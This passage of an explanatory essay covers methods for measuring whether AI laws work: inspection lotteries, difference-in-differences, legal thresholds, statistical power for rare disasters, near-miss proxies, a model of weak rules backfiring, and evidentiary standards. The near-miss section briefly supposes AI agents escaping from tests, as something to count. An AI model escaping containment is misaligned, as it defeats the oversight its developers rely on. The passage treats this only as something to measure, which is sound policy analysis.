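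A larger study, Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off.

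Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the researchers estimated that a visit reduced serious injuries by 4%. The 3% figure is the effect of being chosen in the lottery, whether or not inspectors came, and the 4% figure is the effect of an actual visit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds of figure because they measure different effects. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent.

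European authorities could run a similar lottery among banks and employers that use high-risk AI, since there are thousands of them. The comparison would be reliable only if inspecting one company didn't affect the others. If an uninspected bank tightened its checks because inspectors had visited a rival, the study would understate the benefit of inspections. The evaluator would also need to measure errors the same way in both groups, because inspectors find incidents that would otherwise go unreported.

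### Comparing developers before and after a law

When a regulator can't randomly choose which companies to regulate, an evaluator can compare how regulated and unregulated companies change over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. In the invented example below, testers send the same dangerous requests to every developer's newest model and record how often the model gives useful help.

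| | Year before the law | Year after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated developers | 12% | 6% | Down 6 points |
| Unregulated developers | 14% | 11% | Down 3 points |

The regulated developers improved by 6 points, but the unregulated developers improved by 3 points without the law, so the law's estimated effect is 6 − 3, or 3 points. Someone who looked only at the regulated developers would credit the law with all 6 points.

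This estimate assumes that the regulated developers would also have improved by 3 points without the law. If both groups would have improved by the same percentage instead, the regulated developers would have reached about 9.4%, and the law's effect would be 3.4 points. An evaluator can test the assumption by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate will be too low if unregulated developers copied safeguards that the law forced their competitors to invent. If the unregulated developers would have improved by only 1 point without copying, the law's true effect on the regulated developers was 5 points.

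A *phased introduction*, in which a law reaches some companies earlier than others, allows the same comparison. The EU's rules for hiring software start in December 2027, eight months before those for AI in medical devices. An evaluator could compare the two sectors during those months, but would have to assume that they would have followed similar trends without the rules and that device makers wouldn't change anything early. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, is already advising device makers not to treat the postponement as a reason to pause. Legislators could make the comparison much stronger by choosing at random which companies start first.

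Researchers can also compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer that earns $520 million is probably much like one that earns $480 million. If the larger developer has much better safeguards, the law is a likely reason, provided that nothing else changes at the threshold and companies can't choose which side they are on. Developers may be able to choose their side of the computing threshold, because they can stop training just short of 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois also all use that number, so once all three laws are in force, a comparison there could at best measure their combined effect.

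### Why frontier AI is hard to study

So few companies develop frontier models that one of them can determine the result. Suppose the regulated group in the example has five members, and one fixes a serious flaw for reasons unrelated to the law, which lowers its score from 20% to 5%. The group's average then falls by 3 points, as much as the estimated effect of the law.

It is also hard to find developers that the law doesn't affect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Developers may apply one country's rule to all their users. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable model, the company suspended access for all users, including Americans, according to GlobalCapital's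 *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. An evaluator who compared American users with foreign ones would have found no difference in access and might have concluded that the rule had no effect.

Companies often act before a law applies, as Anthropic did when it published its SB 53 framework in advance. A baseline measured the month before the law takes effect will already include some of the law's influence, so an evaluator should start measuring before legislators propose it. Starting earlier makes the comparison harder, however, because models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so a two-year study might compare models several generations apart. A newer model could be more dangerous than its predecessor and still be safer than it would have been without the law.

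### What researchers have measured so far

Most attempts to measure the effects of an AI law have looked at its side effects. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used patents to test whether the AI Act had held back European invention. They compared the EU with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The mix was about half United States, with smaller shares of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the proposal, the study's measure of AI patenting was 3.8 percentage points higher for the EU than for the mix.

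The researchers then repeated the calculation for 11 other countries as if each had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, so it could easily be due to chance. Even ranking first would have had a 1-in-12 chance (about 8%) of happening at random, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard. It also used only one year of data after the proposal, and none of the Act's duties applied until 2025. The EU was subsidising computer chips and digital research in the same period, which could have raised patenting. The study is useful evidence that the proposal did not cause an immediate collapse in invention, but its conclusion that regulation combined with subsidies fostered innovation is much less certain for AI.

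Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, also found that the Act's announcement did not significantly change the number of AI medical devices approved in the EU. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (International Monetary Fund, 2026) found that when the Act was proposed in April 2021, share prices rose more for companies that combined a large European presence with fast AI hiring. Investors may have thought these companies would cope with the rules better than their competitors, but that isn't evidence about whether their products would become safer.

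Any evaluation of a law should count its costs, including lost benefits such as those patients miss while waiting months for a useful diagnostic tool. But these studies cover only possible costs, not the harm a law prevents. *OECD reviews literature on measuring* (2012), which summarizes research on regulation in general, also says researchers had focused more on costs than on benefits.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, came closer to measuring harm. They tracked 296 reported incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video, and adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. After TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, incidents fell sharply relative to the number expected. After broader measures such as the EU's AI Act, they found no improvement or even a rise.

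It is plausible that rules work when they reach a company that controls how deepfakes spread and fail when they can't reach anonymous users, but the evidence is thin. Reported incidents were close to zero until 2023, so the apparent success of TikTok's policy rests on very few cases. The data end in September 2025, more than a year before the EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems began to apply, so they can't show that the ban failed.

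A strong correlation can also mislead. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents and found 17 times as much compliance with the AI Act when the company had detected the incident itself. Internal monitoring may improve compliance, but, as the paper acknowledges, companies that monitor their systems may also be more careful in general. A regulator could test whether monitoring improves compliance by requiring it at a random selection of companies first.

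### Disasters too rare to count

For the worst harms, even a perfect comparison group wouldn't be enough. Suppose a law cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from 2% to 1% for each developer. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The standard formula gives the number of years of observation needed in each group:

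(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The first bracket reflects the 5% and 80% standards, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the size of the improvement. With 20 regulated and 20 unregulated developers, the study would take more than a century. No government should wait that long for evidence, because by the end there would have been about 46 disasters in the unregulated group and 23 in the regulated one.

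*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a misleading clean record. Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each mission had the same risk, nine successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

### What can stand in for a count of disasters

*Near misses* are more common than disasters. Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance that a developer's AI agents escape from a test from 40% to 20%. By the same formula, an evaluator would need only about 80 developer-years of observation in each group, or 20 developers observed for four years. Counting escapes can substitute for counting disasters only if the two have similar causes. Better-sealed tests might prevent escapes but would not stop a customer from using a released model to build a weapon.

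Researchers can also test a safeguard in an experiment. They could randomly give half the volunteers a model with the safeguard and the other half the same model without it, then ask everyone to attempt a harmless exercise that resembles part of an attack. If 30% succeed without the safeguard and 10% with it, the safeguard reduces success by 20 percentage points. To estimate the law's effect, an evaluator must also find out how many developers added the safeguard because of the law. If 4 in 10 did, the law's average effect across developers is a reduction of 8 points. Real attackers could do better by switching to a model without the safeguard.

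Expert judgment can sometimes find what automatic methods miss in incomplete records. Abraham and colleagues compared news-based records of self-driving car incidents with the crash reports that companies must file in California. The two were barely correlated, and automatic methods applied to the news records revealed almost nothing useful about the official reports. But by reading the news stories and using their knowledge of the industry, the researchers could identify when Waymo and its rival Cruise had expanded. They recommend that expert panels make such judgments. Because the researchers had also analysed the official data, a fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen it.

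Causal models are even cheaper, but their results depend on what their designers assume. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which a regulator responds to incidents by publishing advice, commissioning audits or imposing penalties. The designers specified that an audit cuts a developer's research efficiency by 15% for three rounds. Running the simulation can show what might follow from that loss, such as a competitor taking the lead, but not whether real audits slow research by that much, or at all.

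### How a weak rule could make AI less safe

A theoretical model can still reveal a danger that legislators hadn't considered. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses one to show how a minimum safety standard could reduce safety. The model has three players: a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening.

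The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the added safety quadruples the cost. Both firms care only about profit and always obey the rules if they take part. The table uses the paper's example values and, for simplicity, an equal split of revenue.

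| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. When the rule binds only the specialist, the developer knows that the specialist must bring the product to 0.49 whatever level it starts from. The developer can therefore stop investing in safety and keep its half of the revenue. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it does all the safety investment itself, but it has no reason to exceed the legal minimum. The finished product is slightly less safe than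 it would have been with no rule.

With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, so the loss can be larger. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some weak minimum will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

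Stronger rules for both firms can make the product safer and both firms more profitable. Without them, each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only part of the extra revenue, so both invest too little. Both would gain from promising to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise unless the law made it binding. This could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

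Real developers may behave differently from those in the theoretical model. A developer that sells one AI model to thousands of specialists might not weaken it because of a rule in one sector, and it might fear lawsuits or lost customers if it did. But in the theoretical model, a specialist can replace any safety work the developer skips. A small medical software company probably can't remove an AI model's ability to help design a virus, so losing the developer's safety work could be worse in practice than in the theoretical model.

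To test the theory, an evaluator would need a rule that sets a minimum for specialists in one sector and leaves general-purpose developers alone. New York City's hiring law regulates employers rather than software makers, but it sets no minimum score. With a suitable rule, the evaluator could compare the models developers supplied to that sector with those they supplied elsewhere, before and after the rule took effect. The theory predicts that developers would do less safety work, specialists would do more, and finished products would cluster at the legal minimum. It also predicts that a wider range of minimums would backfire where developers take a larger share of the revenue. If developers' models stayed just as safe, the theory would be wrong about that market.

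### How much evidence should come before a law

Legislators have to act before most of this evidence is available, and researchers disagree about how much evidence legislators should demand. Casper and colleagues quote an essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who say that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Supporters of this approach want to know a model's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Without that information, a government might restrict AI models when it could protect people better by checking who buys the materials for making a virus.

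They want governments to pursue more testing before release, more disclosure, better incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers, rather than wait passively. They also suggest agreeing in advance on how governments will respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do if that evidence appears.

The main problem with a high standard of evidence is that it may be impossible to meet in time. The calculation above shows why counting disasters won't meet it in time. Companies also control much of the other evidence and have reasons not to produce it. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue the company. If legislators wait for evidence before requiring companies to record risks, that evidence may never exist.

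Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce more evidence, including registering powerful models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 already addresses several of them.

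They consider the risk of registering too many models "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. That is fair for a short form, but process rules can do more harm than wasting time. Legislators might pass a disclosure rule and feel they no longer need a stronger one. They might also justify a law by the lack of evidence, and it could then stay in force indefinitely without producing any. To prevent this, legislators could specify what they expect to learn and by when, and have the law expire if they haven't learned it.

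The two sides agree about most disclosure rules. They disagree mainly about costly restrictions on dangers that haven't yet caused a disaster, and the usual 5% standard is the wrong test for those restrictions. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a proposed rule would cost $500 million a year. If the rule halves the danger, it prevents $1 billion in expected damage a year. If it might instead do nothing, it is still worth its cost as long as the chance that it works is above 50%. Legislators could learn whether it is above 50% from near misses and tests of safeguards long before they could learn it from a count of disasters. If the same rule cost $5 billion a year, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.
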